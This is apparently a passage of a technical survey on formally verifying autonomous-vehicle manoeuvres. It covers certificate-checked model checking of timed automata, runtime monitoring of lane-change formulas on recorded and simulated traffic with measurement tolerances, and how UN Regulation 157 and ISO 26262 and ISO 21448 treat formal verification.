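### Checking the model checker

If a model checker reports a violation, the engineer can replay the trace to see whether the violation is real. A report that no violation exists is harder to check, and a bug in the tool could make it wrong. Simon Wimmer and Peter Lammich addressed this with Munta, a model checker for timed automata that they proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Munta is slower than UPPAAL and accepts a smaller modelling language.

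A faster alternative is to let an ordinary tool do the search and give its result to a small, verified program for checking. The tool supplies a certificate, which for a safety property can be the list of explored locations and zones. For the signalling car from the first section and the property that it is never still moving across after 7 seconds, the list has four entries:

| Location | Zone |
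|---|---|
| Cruise | x = y |
| Signal | x = y and x ≤ 3 |
| Move | x ≤ 4 and 1 ≤ y − x ≤ 3 |
| Cruise | x ≥ 2 and 1 ≤ y − x ≤ 3 |

The checking program confirms that the starting state is in the list, that every edge from an entry leads into another entry, and that no entry contains a forbidden state. In the zone for Move, y is at most 7, so the property holds. The check does not depend on how the tool found the list.

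A certificate for liveness also has to show that no loop avoids the goal forever. Wimmer and colleagues developed such certificates in *Certifying Emptiness of Timed Büchi Automata* and used a verified program to check results from TChecker and Imitator. Schwammberger's results for the lane-change protocol come from UPPAAL alone. Certification would protect them against errors in UPPAAL, but not against a wrong model or formula.

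### Monitoring recorded and live traffic

Engineers can also test the formulas on real driving. *Monitoring of Traffic Manoeuvres with Imprecise Information* (Ody, 2017) presents a procedure that checks whether an MLSL formula holds throughout a recording. The procedure translates both into a statement about real numbers, and an algorithm can always decide whether such a statement is true.

In Ody's example, car E drives at 12 m/s and claims lane 2, where car D is ahead at 18 m/s. At the start, E's claim overlaps D's reservation by 5 m. D is pulling away at 6 m/s, so the overlap disappears after 0.83 seconds. When E reserves the lane at 1.1 seconds, the two envelopes are 1.6 m apart.

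Measurements are never exact, so Ody extended the procedure to allow for errors of up to ε in time and δ in position. The formula then has to hold for every course of events within these tolerances. In the worst case, E reserved the lane ε seconds earlier and the cars were 2δ closer together than recorded, which leaves 1.6 − 6ε − 2δ metres between the envelopes. This gap is 0.2 m if ε = 0.1 s and δ = 0.4 m. If δ is 0.6 m instead, the envelopes may have overlapped, so the recording no longer shows that the manoeuvre was safe.

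Monitoring can also test the premises of a proof. In the same recording, D approaches car C, which is ahead of it in lane 2 and moving at only 6 m/s. After 1.17 seconds, D's reservation reaches C's. Premise A2 of the safety theorem is that distance controllers prevent this. A monitor would report that it happened.

Recordings can also come from simulations. In *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022), Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues turn Highway Code rules into yes-or-no questions about a simulated drive, such as whether the car was signalling left before it turned left. They propose running simulations at the limits of a proof's assumptions, where the proof is most likely to stop applying to real traffic.

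On the road, a monitor can check a plan before the car carries it out, as SanDRA does. *From Specifications to Behavior* (Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll, 2019) checks the manoeuvres a planner could choose against traffic rules written in temporal logic.

### What regulations and standards require

UN Regulation No. 157 requires the manufacturer to document why the system is safe and how it handles failures, but it does not require model checking. The approval authority assesses this documentation and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. The regulation also allows manufacturers to verify the safety concept with simulation tools and mathematical models, particularly for scenarios that are hard to test physically. They must show that the tool is valid for the scenario and compare its results with physical tests. A model checker's result could therefore support an application, but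 only with evidence that the model matches the car.

ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, recommends formal verification in its part on software for the two highest of four risk levels, but does not require it. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian consider Supremica and TLA+ best suited to the standard's requirements for system and software design, and SPARK best suited to its requirements for individual program units. They point out that the standard does not address the problems specific to autonomous driving.

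A planner can cause a crash without malfunctioning, for instance because its designers never considered a second car ahead. ISO 21448 covers such cases and, according to König and colleagues, calls on developers to minimise the number of unsafe scenarios, including unknown ones. Model checking can help with the unknown ones because nobody has to describe a scenario in advance. Labzhaniia and colleagues report, however, that industry still mostly tests cars in a library of chosen scenarios.
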